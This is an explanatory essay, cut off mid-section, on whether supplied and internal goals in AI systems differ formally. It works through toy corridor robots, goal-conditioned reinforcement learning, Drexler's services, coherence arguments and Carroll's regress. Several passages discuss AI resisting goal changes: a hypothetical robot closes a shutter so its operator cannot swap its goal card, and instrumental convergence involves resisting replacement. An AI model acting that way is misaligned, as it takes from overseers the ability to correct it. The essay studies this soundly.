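# Is the difference between supplied and internal goals formally trivial?

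## Supplied goals, internal goals and the charge of triviality

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can have a *supplied goal*, which it receives as an input and which can differ from one run to the next. For example, a car's navigation program plans a route to any address the driver types in. A system can also have an *internal goal*, which is part of its design and which it pursues whatever its goal input contains, if it has a goal input at all. For example, a typical chess program plays to win whoever uses it, and has no setting that makes it play to lose.

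Some writers on the safety of advanced AI consider the difference between supplied and internal goals important, since a system that does the task it receives and then stops looks easier to manage than one that works towards an end of its own. But there is a short formal argument that the difference is only verbal, because the same machine fits either description. How much that argument proves depends on some definitions.

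### States, policies and goals

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard version. A *state*, s, is the situation at one moment. An *action*, a, is something the system can do in that situation, and it leads with some probability to a next state, s′. A *reward function*, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each of these steps. An *episode* is one bounded run of a task, after which the situation returns to a starting state. The learner tries to maximise the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

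A *policy*, π, is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. Training shapes the policy. The reward function is separate, and the learner usually receives only the rewards for the steps it takes, not the function that produces them. A *utility function*, a term from decision theory, is similar to a reward function but assigns a number to a whole outcome rather than a single step.

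A *fixed-objective agent* has a policy π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, designed or trained to maximise one reward or utility function. That function is not an argument of the policy. A *goal-conditioned system* has a policy π(a | s, g), which takes a goal g as one of its arguments. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the usual training setup, in which each goal has its own reward function and every episode begins by drawing a starting state and a goal. The goal stays fixed until the episode ends, and the system receives it with the current state at each step.

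In a toy case, a robot starts each episode in cell 3 of a corridor with five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At every step it moves one cell or stays where it is. A card on the wall reads either L, for "go to cell 1", or R, for "go to cell 5". One robot, the card robot, reads the card, while another, the fixed robot, always goes to cell 1. Both robots' complete policies fit in a small table.

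| Cell | Card robot, card L | Card robot, card R | Fixed robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | right | stay |
| 2 | left | right | left |
| 3 | left | right | left |
| 4 | left | right | left |
| 5 | left | stay | left |

Suppose an episode lasts four steps, and the reward function for L gives 1 point for every step that ends in cell 1. A robot that heads straight there arrives on its second step and scores 3, the maximum. The reward function for R does the same for cell 5. If the card determines which reward function is used, the card robot scores 3 with either card, while the fixed robot scores 3 when the card shows L and 0 when it shows R. The fixed robot scores 3 every time if the reward function for L is always used.

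On this picture, a goal is more than the letter on the card. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact code (here the letter) paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal (here the payment rule). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, adds a continuation function that sets the timescale for achieving the goal. So "be in cell 1 during these four steps" and "be in cell 1 for as long as possible" count as different goals, even though the same letter could stand for both, and the difference matters a good deal for safety.

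### Four meanings of "internal"

The definition of an internal goal given above concerns only behaviour. People who call a goal internal often mean something else, and they may mean at least four different things: where the goal came from, where the system represents it, how long it lasts, and whether the system defends it. It is easy to construct cases in the corridor where these do not go together.

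Start with origin. In the standard multi-goal setting, as Colas and colleagues describe it, engineers define the set of goals and the experimenter assigns them. Their own interest is in "autotelic" agents (from the Greek for "self" and "end"), which generate their own goals and then train themselves to reach them. They also remark that one can often turn an ordinary goal-conditioned learner into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside the agent. In the corridor, that amounts to bolting a small printer onto the card robot, which tosses a coin at the start of each episode and prints L or R. The goal now originates inside the robot. Yet not one entry in the robot's table has changed, and it still does whatever the card tells it. The fixed robot, meanwhile, got its goal from the engineer who wired it. If origin is the test, the robot with the printer has the internal goal and the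 fixed robot does not. (Whether the printer really is part of the robot depends on the *system boundary*, the line one draws between the system and its input. Nothing in the hardware settles where that line goes.)

Asking whether a goal is represented inside the robot sorts the cases differently. Colas and colleagues start from Elliot and Fryer's definition in psychology, on which a goal is a cognitive representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. The nearest thing in a robot is a stored target. The card robot might well have one, because its camera reads the card and writes L into memory. The goal is then inside the machine, although a person wrote the card. The fixed robot may have no stored target, since its column in the table contains the words "left" and "stay", and no entry marks cell 1 as a destination. But an engineer could also build a fixed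 robot that stores "target: cell 1" and computes a path to it at each step, and an observer in the corridor could not tell the two designs apart. Trained systems can also act towards a goal without storing it, since a learner that never had access to its reward function need not contain a copy of it.

Duration seems more promising, though the difference depends partly on how people use the machines. The fixed robot's goal persists through every reset, while the card robot's goal lasts one episode. But if someone left the card at L for a year, the card robot would head for cell 1 for a year, and if someone scrapped the fixed robot after a single run, its goal would have lasted four steps.

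A system defends a goal if it would act to stop somebody changing it. Neither robot does this, because neither has an action that could prevent the change. An engineer can open the fixed robot overnight and swap "left" for "right" throughout. But if the card robot had a shutter for its card and an action that closed it, a version of the robot could read L and close the shutter before the operator replaced the card with R. That robot would be defending its goal, even though the goal had come from outside a moment earlier. So a system can defend a supplied goal, and can fail to defend an internal one, even if the internal goal is permanent.

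An argument that moves from one of these meanings to another therefore needs a reason for the step. Someone who says "The operator supplied the goal, so the system will let the operator change it" is inferring from the goal's origin that the system won't defend it, and the robot with the shutter is a counterexample.

### Services and agents

The dispute about whether the distinction is real is interesting largely because of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler objected to the habit, in earlier work on advanced AI, of picturing any very capable system as a single rational agent with a utility function over the future of the world. He proposed thinking of AI systems as services, because they mostly perform tasks for someone. He called the resulting picture Comprehensive AI Services.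 It consists of a large and growing collection of task-performing systems, including some that develop new services, and together they could do anything a general-purpose agent could do.

Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system whose work is bounded, with limits on what it has to deliver, the resources it uses and the time it takes. Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. A superb translator might need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but it is still a function from one string of text to another. In a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he denied that such a translator is an agent, however much it knows. He accepted that some services are agents, such as a self-driving car, which plans and acts in the world but pursues a bounded task with a bounded goal.

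Drexler thus distinguishes bounded tasks from open-ended goals. He does not explicitly distinguish supplied goals from internal ones, but the two distinctions nearly coincide in his examples. A client gives the translator a sentence or the car a destination, and once the job is done, the next client may ask for something unrelated. The agent in the older picture, by contrast, pursues the same goal in every situation.

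Drexler's argument that services are easier to manage responds to an older worry based on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that for a wide range of final goals, an agent does better if it also preserves itself, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its own intelligence and technology, and acquires resources. Drexler replied that these sub-goals help only when the final goal concerns the future. He noted that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence. For such a system, acquiring computers or resisting replacement would be wasted effort, and developers who optimise it for speed and efficiency will tend to remove that effort. He concluded that an architecture built from services can readily avoid the classic risks of a self-modifying utility maximiser.

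He qualified this in places. He noted that a narrow goal is not necessarily a bounded one, recalling a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. He also accepted that people could combine services into a full agent, and that troublesome agent-like behaviour might emerge unplanned. Shah pointed out that the usual worry is about systems that keep learning or planning while in use, and he thought the report had not properly engaged with this worry. He also expected a single integrated agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once anyone could build one.

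These disagreements are about what people will build and how it will behave. They rest on the assumption that supplied and internal goals differ.

### The charge of triviality

The charge of triviality attacks that assumption, and it has two halves:

- Anyone can describe a fixed-objective agent as a system that reads its goal from an input, by adding an input that always holds the same goal.
- Anyone can describe a system that takes goals as input as an agent with one fixed objective, because it computes one fixed function from everything it receives, the goal included, to what it does.

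The table of policies makes both halves plausible before any proof. The column for the fixed robot is identical to the column for the card robot with card L, so the fixed robot behaves exactly like a card robot with an L glued permanently in front of its camera. Going the other way, the card robot's two columns together form one unchanging rule, and the rule has an obvious objective: be in the cell that the card names. (The formal versions need some care about what counts as an input.)

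If supplied and internal goals are only two ways of describing the same machine, the difference between them cannot support Drexler's expectation. The machine behaves the same way under either description, so it cannot be manageable when called a "service" and dangerous when called an "agent". Anyone who hopes supplied goals will bring safety would have to name some other property that provides it.

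The charge resembles an older and broader argument. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts an argument of Shah's that starts from the observation that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Even a creature that merely twitches is a perfect maximiser, given a utility function that ranks its exact twitches highest. Drexler made a similar point about a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which economists and AI theorists often cite. The theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must be maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler observed that meeting the conditions "can be a trivial constraint", because an agent that does nothing satisfies them, and so does an agent that acts only once and therefore can't be inconsistent. He used this to show that calling a translator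 a rational agent tells us almost nothing about whether it is dangerous. It is a good argument, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to rest safety on the word "service", because similar reasoning seems to make that word uninformative too.

The charge of triviality does not apply to another of Drexler's arguments, because the charge concerns two descriptions of a single system and this argument concerns how many separate systems a client can consult. When several services compete, a client can consult one and then ask a rival to criticise the answer. Drexler pointed out that this option disappears from the model if the whole set of services is treated as a single agent.

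For a single system, a *redescription* here means a second formal description that leaves input-output behaviour unchanged. A real difference could therefore still show up in behaviour, if that includes *counterfactual behaviour*, meaning what the system would do under inputs or circumstances that did not occur. The first candidate is how behaviour varies with the goal input. If the card is changed from L to R, the card robot turns round while the fixed robot carries on to cell 1. The second is what carries over between tasks, for instance whether a robot would give up reward in this episode to be better placed in the next. The third is what the system would do to protect or change its goal if it had a shutter to close or could write the card itself.

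## How each kind of system can be redescribed as the other

The claim that the difference is formally trivial depends on two constructions. One redescribes a system with a supplied goal as a system with an internal goal, and the other does the reverse. Each takes at most a few lines of mathematics, and the corridor robots can illustrate every step.

### From a supplied goal to one fixed objective

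The redescription counts the goal as part of the state. In the corridor, the robot's state might then be "cell 3, with card L", written (3, L), instead of just "cell 3". Five cells and two letters give ten of these enlarged states, and the card robot's table already has one entry for each.

Researchers do this routinely, because it lets them use algorithms and theorems that others wrote for a single reward function. The formal name for the setting of states, actions and rewards is a Markov decision process, and P(s′ | s, a) stands for the probability of each next state. Watanabe, Strong and Eldar (2022), in *SHIRO*, add goals in the usual way, by writing the reward as R(s, a, g). (Apart from the goal, this reward depends only on the current state and the action. That is no loss in the corridor, where the cell and the move together determine the next cell.) A policy's score is its expected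 total reward,

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, g) + γR(s₁, a₁, g) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, g) + … ],

where γ is a discount, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. The average runs over the goals as well as over whatever happens by chance afterwards.

Now define a second process that has no separate goals. Its states are the pairs (s, g), and its reward function is R\*((s, g), a) = R(s, a, g). Its transition rule is

P\*((s′, g′) | (s, g), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if g′ = g, and 0 if g′ ≠ g.

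*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) gives essentially this construction. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on robot control, also writes the condition g′ = g into its transition rule, so the goal stays the same from one step to the next. The policy is unchanged: π\*(a | (s, g)) = π(a | s, g).

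The two processes give every policy the same score. In the original process, the probability of an episode is the probability of the starting state and goal, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. The new process has the same product with one extra factor per step, which is 1 if the goal has stayed the same and 0 if it has changed. Episodes in which the goal changes therefore have probability zero, and all the others keep their original probability. These episodes also keep their rewards, because R\* is only R in different notation. So a policy that maximises the score in one process also maximises it in the other.

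In the corridor, R\* gives 1 point for each step that ends in (1, L) or (5, R), and nothing for steps that end in the other eight states. The card robot scores 3 from either start. Its single policy maximises a single reward function that stays the same across episodes. The ten states form two separate corridors, one for L and one for R, and no action takes the robot from one to the other.

The new objective also includes the probabilities of the goals. Suppose L comes up in nine episodes out of ten. A robot that always goes left then averages 2.7 points and a robot that always goes right averages 0.3, while the card robot still gets 3. If the robot's memory had room for only one column of the table, the best choice of column would depend on how often each letter came up. Similarly, when a neural network has limited capacity for many goals, training may worsen its performance on a rare goal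 to improve it on a common one. If a letter never comes up, the objective doesn't constrain what the robot would do on seeing it.

A policy that maximises the reward need not achieve the goals, either. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* points out that the reward must first agree with the goal, meaning that the actions with the highest total reward are exactly those that reach the goal in the fewest steps. If the engineer had carelessly given 2 points for every step that ends in cell 2 while the card shows L, the best robot would stop in cell 2 and stay there. The proof would still hold, but the fixed objective it produces would be the reward rule, whatever anyone meant by the letter.

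### From a fixed objective to a supplied goal

Redescribing a system with an internal goal as one with a supplied goal is easier. Take a policy π(a | s) and its reward function R(s, a), and let the set of goals contain a single member, g₀. Then define π′(a | s, g₀) = π(a | s) and R′(s, a, g₀) = R(s, a). The result is formally a goal-conditioned system that behaves exactly as the original did. In the corridor example, this corresponds to gluing an L in front of the robot's camera.

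Alternatively, the policy can accept any number of goals and ignore them, so that π′(a | s, g) = π(a | s) for every g. An example is a robot that has a card slot but cannot read the card because its lens is painted over, so the two columns of its table are identical. The reward must ignore the card too, because otherwise the robot would no longer maximise it.

The glued card and the painted lens differ in one respect. The formal description of the robot with the painted lens specifies that it goes left when the card shows R, but the description of the robot with the glued card has no column for R. If someone replaced the L on the glued card with an R, the description wouldn't determine whether the robot would turn round.

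A robot without a card has two possible moves in each end cell and three in each middle cell, which makes 108 possible tables. A robot with a two-letter card needs one such table for each letter, so there are 108 × 108 = 11,664 possible pairs. The two tables are identical in only 108 of these pairs, just under 1%. So anyone can describe the fixed robot as a card-reading robot with a painted lens, but few card-reading robots are like this.

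### The same constructions for programs

Programmers call these moves *currying* and *partial application*. Suppose f(g, s) is a function that takes a goal and a state and returns an action. Currying, named after the logician Haskell Curry, turns f into a function F that takes only the goal and returns a function of the state: F(g)(s) = f(g, s). Nothing is lost, since F can always be turned back into f. Partial application fills in one argument and leaves the others open. Filling in L for g gives f(L, s), which is the fixed robot.

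Stephen Kleene's s-m-n theorem extends this from functions to the text of programs. Number all possible programs, and write φₑ for the function that program number e computes. By the theorem there is a computable function s such that

φ_{s(e, g)}(x) = φₑ(g, x) for every e, g and x.

In the name, m counts the inputs that are filled in and n counts those left open. Here there is one of each. A simple mechanical procedure takes any program with a goal input, together with a goal, and returns a program with that goal written into it. The procedure can do this without running or analysing the program, by adding a line at the top that sets g to L. The same edit would turn a car's navigation program into one that always plans routes to the same address.

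The opposite direction also has a stronger version. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that there is a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine as input and reproduces its behaviour. In Kleene's notation, some program u satisfies φᵤ(e, x) = φₑ(x) for every e and x. The fixed robot's entire description, including whatever makes it head for cell 1, can therefore be an input to a general-purpose computer. Similarly, a chess program has an internal goal, but the program itself is an input supplied to the laptop that runs it.

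These results concern only which output each input produces. They do not cover running time or memory use, and simulation on a universal machine usually takes extra time. They also do not cover what happens when someone edits the line that sets g, because that edit is not one of the program's inputs.

### Goal-completeness

The universal machine also inspired a forecast by Liron Shapira, who writes about the risks of AI. He calls a system *goal-complete* if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and outputs a series of actions that effectively steer the future towards that goal. He expects AI to converge on a general engine for reaching goals, into which users insert a particular goal, much as electronics converged on general-purpose chips. In the 1970s a video game such as Breakout had purpose-built circuits, but today game consoles, microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes all run software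 on general-purpose chips.

One commenter replied that the term has no rigorous meaning, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. By this theorem, no search method does better than blind search when averaged over all possible functions from a finite set of options to a set of values. On this view, a generator of random actions is as good as a superintelligence, averaged over all goals. Most goals, written out rigorously, would specify a position for every atom in the universe, and a person would do no better at those than by flipping a coin. Others answered that the goals we face are not a random sample of all possible functions. Shapira added that nobody holds universal computers to such a standard, since most Turing machines produce vast, nearly random outputs that no device on earth could print.

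A more direct answer is that the theorem is about methods that learn the function only by trying options, while a goal-complete system receives the goal at the outset. Suppose a coin toss decides, separately for each of the five cells, whether that cell gives 1 point per step. A robot with no information about the results averages 2 points in a four-step episode, whatever route it takes. A robot that reads the whole pattern from a card can go to the nearest cell that gives points and stay there, and it averages about 3.8 across all possible patterns, weighted equally. The point about atoms still holds, but it concerns the limits of anyone's power over the world and has little to do with the theorem.

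The analogy's weakness is the word "effectively". The same commenter noted that a system which tries random actions for ever will eventually achieve almost any goal, and Shapira agreed that this is a degenerate case of his concept. A universal machine reproduces another machine's output exactly, whereas goal-completeness comes in degrees and no theorem guarantees it. Goal-completeness also gives only limited support to the charge of triviality. Giving a clumsy system's goal to a capable one changes the behaviour, so the second system is not a redescription of the first.

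### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The argument of Shah's that twitching maximises expected utility is a more sweeping relative of the first construction. It works for any deterministic policy. Let h be the history, meaning everything that has happened so far, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and any departure costs it a point. So the policy maximises U. (If a departure could lengthen the episode, an agent might give up a point now to gain several later. A commenter suggested the repair, which is to pay nothing at all after the first departure.)

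A third robot paces, stepping left from cell 3, then right from cell 2, and repeating this until the episode ends. It scores 0 with either card, but 4 out of 4 under its own U.

The card robot also has a perfect U of this kind, so there are now two candidate fixed objectives for it, R\* and U, but R\* is more useful. Suppose the engineer extends the corridor to nine cells and lets the letter R stand for cell 9. With that one change to R\*, she can use it to predict what a competent robot will do in the new cells, but she can't predict anything about them from U, because U is only a copy of the old table.

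Drexler's point about trivially rational agents also covers an agent that values all outcomes equally. He extends it to any predictive model, which he treats as a fixed function. His translator is one such model. Others might map a state and an action to a predicted outcome, or an outcome to predicted human approval. Greater knowledge can improve such a function, but applying the function cannot violate the conditions for rational choice. Drexler imagined a car that drives to its user's chosen destination and steers using a superintelligent predictor of human approval.

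The second half of the charge is appealing partly because the word "fixed" is ambiguous here. A fixed function always returns the same output for the same input, which is true of any program that has no memory and uses no random numbers. A fixed objective is something a system maximises. Getting from a fixed function to a fixed objective takes a further step, such as constructing R\* or U, and U can be constructed for anything.

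Formal definitions of agency have the same problem. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), part of a causal model counts as an agent if it responds rationally given some utility function. If a constant utility function is allowed, every variable qualifies. The paper concludes that modelling something this way leads to no false predictions, but also to no informative ones. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar objection to an unqualified behavioural definition, which would make any agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence. The fixed robot, for example, does everything it can to bring about good weather, because nothing it can do makes a difference. The paper notes that one existing measure may already handle such cases, since it gives a score of 0 to a mouse in a grid with no cheese.

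### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Many utility functions can fit the same behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot identify the right one. Their paper is about human preferences, but the mathematics applies equally to robots.

An agent can be modelled as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. It is a very general goal-conditioned system, and p(R) = π is an instance of partial application, since fixing the reward function as R gives the policy π. An observer who knows π wants to infer R.

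But for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner can return π for every reward function. For the fixed robot, the following pairs all produce the same column of moves.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the best course of action | 1 for each step that ends in cell 1 |
| Picks the worst course of action | −1 for each step that ends in cell 1 |
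| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move in the robot's column, 0 for others |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move in the robot's column, 0 for others |

The second row describes a robot for which cell 1 is the worst place in the corridor and which is as bad as possible at avoiding it. The fourth row is essentially Shah's construction.

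The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair, and the surprise in the paper is that this fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Any pair that yields π contains enough information to compute π, so it cannot be much simpler than π. The pairs in the last three rows consist of π and a few extra lines of code. They are therefore about as simple as any pair can be, and the authors argue that a sensible account of a human being, with recognisable values and recognisable mistakes, would be more complex. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost no complexity either. (The measure depends on the programming language, and they admit that one could contrive a language in which their result fails.)

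The practical stakes are high if a machine is supposed to infer what people want and then act on it. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible. Watching a person for longer does not help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows the person's complete policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise. The paper concludes that the observer has to bring in assumptions about what people value or how they reason. This observer has only one policy to go on, whereas an observer of the card robot can also compare how the robot behaves under different goals.

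### When a utility function says something

In the AI Impacts essay, Katja Grace accepted Shah's construction but rejected the inference that we can learn nothing about behaviour from coherence arguments. If every behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, then coherence alone cannot rule out any behaviour, but it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an outside observer can invent a suitable utility function.

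She illustrated this with an assistant program that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something like what it could have had for $5. The program may have wanted that exact sequence of deals, but if it wants its user to have both a gym and money, and weighs the two inconsistently, then it or its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and its behaviour will change. Grace conceded that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that the arguments may not apply to a system without anything like preferences.

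Her other example is a pair of parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but for different internal reasons. The example is a fair objection to judging by past behaviour alone, but not to the two constructions, which also preserve counterfactual behaviour. If one partner in the second car gave way, that car would drive off and the first would still have no reason to move, so neither car is a redescription of the other.

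Ronny Fernandez suggested a different test in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He granted that every system maximises some utility function and asked when that is a good way to predict it. He proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot. A program that models the whole world and picks the action with the highest utility, under a function that favours exactly these twitches, would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program, by contrast, is far easier to predict by asking what one would do to win than by working through its source code by hand. The choice of programming language affects the comparison of program lengths only by an additive constant.

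Shah answered that the everyday version of this test is too broad. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, but they need not worry that the laptops will take over the world. Another commenter doubted that the test would be much use in advance, because finding out whether a proposed system is best modelled as a maximiser requires working out how it would behave, and by then the safety question could be answered directly.

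The theorem about planners and rewards is compatible with Fernandez's test, although both concern the length of programs. Suppose the shortest program that predicts some robot's behavior contains a map, a destination and a route-finder. A planner that ignores the reward, paired with a reward of 0 everywhere, is then nearly as short, because the planner can contain that entire program. The destination is still in the planner, even though the formal reward is zero. Fernandez's test depends on how the shortest program works, which the split into planner and reward does not capture.

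In the later debate over Shah's argument, one critic made a point that matters more for supplied and internal goals. The critic said that the appeal to arbitrary preferences over whole histories works less well once someone specifies a system's full counterfactual behaviour, and that this is often possible in practice. Shah agreed that the claim then has content. He had been criticising the argument, made without any details about the system, that intelligence or coherence is dangerous in itself.

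As stated, the concession is too generous, because Shah's U and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already cover the complete policy, including what the agent does after histories that never occur. Counterfactual behaviour rules anything out only when there is also a limit on what the utility function may depend on. Suppose we have seen the pacing robot take only one step, from cell 3 to cell 2. This fits a preference for cell 1 or for cell 2, among many others. Then we learn that in cell 2 it would step back to cell 3. If utility may depend on the whole history, some utility function still fits this behaviour. But if utility depends only on the cell, and cells 2 and 3 have different values, no utility function makes this robot a maximiser, because over four steps it would do better to stay in whichever of the two cells is worth more.

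Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), found this kind of limit awkward to justify. An agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco looks incoherent if only its location counts, but not if it likes round trips. Strictly speaking, the agent never returns to the same state, since it is a little older and has new memories. No theorem requires utility to depend on states of the world at a single moment, and some reasonable goals can't be described that way, such as Ngo's example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. He added that Drexler's services can't be described that way either, since limits on time and resources apply to a whole stretch of activity. Ngo later lost confidence in the details of his definitions, though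 not in the main argument.

So we can predict a system's behavior from a utility function only if we also assume which differences between outcomes can matter to it. For the corridor robots, that assumption comes from the engineer's payment rule.

### What the constructions prove

Both constructions begin by choosing a system boundary. If the card counts as input, the card robot is a goal-conditioned system. If the boundary includes both the robot and a card that reads L, the combined system has no goal input and behaves exactly like the fixed robot. Input-output behaviour is defined only relative to a boundary, and the boundary has to stay the same when two descriptions are compared.

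For a given boundary, then, there is a fixed-objective description of every goal-conditioned system that maximises its expected reward, and a goal-conditioned description of every fixed-objective agent. In each case the input-output behaviour is identical, down to what the system would do on inputs it never receives, provided that the description covers those inputs. The first of these results also depends on a condition that is easy to overlook:

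> **Assumption:** nothing the system does can change the goal g during an episode.

The condition g′ = g in the transition rule means that the goal stays fixed throughout an episode. The proof uses this condition to show that each policy gets the same score in both processes. Without it, "the reward for the goal" could refer to either the goal at the start of the episode or the current goal. Later sections examine what follows when this assumption is dropped.

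Engineers rely on this assumption in practice. The method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* stores failed episodes and replays them to the learner with a different goal, usually one the system happened to reach. If an untrained robot wanders into cell 1 while the card shows R, the record of its moves is also a record of success under L. Relabelling the record is valid only because the goal affects what the system does but not how the environment responds. If card L also unlocked a door, the relabelled record could be false. In a test task where the learner flips bits one at a time to match a target string, a standard algorithm handled strings of up to 13 bits, and adding this method raised the limit to 50.

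Whether g stays constant can depend on how one encodes it. Watanabe and colleagues built a system in which a high-level policy gives a low-level policy a new sub-goal every ten steps. The sub-goal is a displacement, such as "two cells to the left". After each step a formula subtracts the distance already covered, so the goal input changes every time the robot moves, although it still refers to the same place. After ten steps, the high-level policy chooses a new place based on where the low-level policy has ended up, so the low-level policy's actions help determine its next goal. For the low-level policy, then, the assumption holds only within each stretch of ten steps.

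## Whether following instructions is itself an internal goal

The card robot follows whichever card it sees, so a critic could say that it already has an internal goal of obeying. It pursues that goal whatever is written on the card, as the definition requires. Drexler's services would then also have a permanent goal of their own, and a client who asks for a translation would only be supplying the details of that goal.

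The charge of triviality was that two descriptions of one machine are interchangeable. The objection from obedience is that a supplied goal always rests on an internal one. As a list of premises, it runs:

1. A goal-conditioned system reliably does what its goal input says.
2. Nothing reliably pursues a result without a standing aim to bring that result about.
3. The aim of doing what the goal input says did not come from the goal input.
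4. So every goal-conditioned system has at least one internal goal, obedience.

### Which premises hold

The word "every" is too strong. A robot with a painted lens is formally goal-conditioned, but it ignores its card. The robot whose engineer carelessly gave 2 points for cell 2 follows a constant rule other than obedience. A robot wired so that L sends it to cell 5 and R sends it to cell 1 has a table as regular as the card robot's, but it does the opposite of what its user asks. So the objection covers only systems that follow instructions roughly as their users mean them, though that still includes most of the systems anybody would want to use.

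Obedience can't come entirely from the goal input, even though one instruction can require obedience to another. A company that builds a product on a language model may start each conversation with an instruction to do what the user asks. Similarly, if a large card in the corridor read "obey the small card", obeying the small card would be a supplied goal. But the robot would already have to follow the large card, and nothing printed on that card could make it do so. Adding a third card that read "obey the large card" wouldn't help, because the robot would already have to follow the third card. The universal machine has the same limit. Any program can be its input, but the routine that fetches and carries out each line has to be there beforehand.

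The critic is right that a goal-conditioned system always has a *standing rule*, the part that nobody supplies as input and that determines how the system uses a supplied goal. But whether the standing rule is an aim depends on whether reliably pursuing a goal requires having an aim.

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume can defend that claim by arguing that information alone motivates nobody, and that every motive comes from some desire. Reading an L only teaches the robot a fact, so something else has to make it act on that fact. But many of these philosophers use "desire" broadly, for any state that disposes its owner to act. In that sense the card robot does want to obey, but this means only that it is disposed to do what it reliably does. An obedience worth worrying about would also have to lead the system to find new means to the same end when the old ones failed, or to arrange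 things in advance so that obeying was easier.

### The Tortoise's regress

Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) gives a good reason to doubt that every reliable rule is an aim in this stronger sense. The Tortoise picks out two steps from Euclid's first proposition: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles expects anyone who accepts A and B to accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B, but doesn't accept that if they are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

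Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant the missing hypothetical, and the Tortoise does so once Achilles has written it down as C. But the Tortoise says he could accept A, B and C and still doubt that Z follows. Achilles then needs another hypothetical, D, and after that E. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

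The dialogue appeared in the journal *Mind*, and nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's 2017 introduction, also called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic but disagree about what went wrong in it. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* mentions a 1999 article by Isashiki Takahiro that surveys previous solutions, concludes that they all fail, and starts developing a new one.

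According to a common diagnosis, Achilles's mistake is agreeing to write the rule of inference down as another premise. However many premises are listed, someone still has to infer the conclusion from them. The philosopher Peter Winch, whom Fandom quotes, took the lesson to be that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Formal logic supports this, since many textbook systems can replace nearly every rule of inference with an axiom but must keep at least one rule, usually the one that goes from "A" and "if A then B" to "B".

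The Tortoise's regress also arises for the card robot if every step from instruction to action requires an aim. After reading L, the robot would need the aim "do what the card says" before it could move left. To get from L and that aim to a move, it would need a second aim, "act on the aim of doing what the card says", and then a third, without end. But the robot does move left, so at some point a rule operates in it that is not a further aim. Reliable behaviour therefore does not always require a standing aim.

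Philosophers have made the same regress argument about practical reasoning. Someone might want tea, know that she must boil water to get it, and still have no inclination to boil any. A further desire to take the necessary means to her ends would not help. Boiling water would then be a means to satisfying that desire too, and she would be no more inclined to take the means to satisfying it than she was to take the means to getting tea.

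The analogy has limits. Carroll's puzzle concerns what a reasoner must accept, and the tortoise can keep refusing forever, whereas the robot's wiring turns its wheels whether or not anything justifies it. This difference helps the reply to the critic, since a cause can end a regress where a reason might not. A more serious limit is that the regress shows only that some rule in the system is not an aim, without identifying which one. An engineer could build a robot that stores "do what the card says" as a target and plans how to reach it, using a planning routine that is not itself an aim. That robot would have obedience as an internal goal in the full sense. So the objection fails as a proof about every goal-conditioned system, but it could still be true of a particular one.

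### Three robots that obey

"It does what the card says" can describe three different robots.

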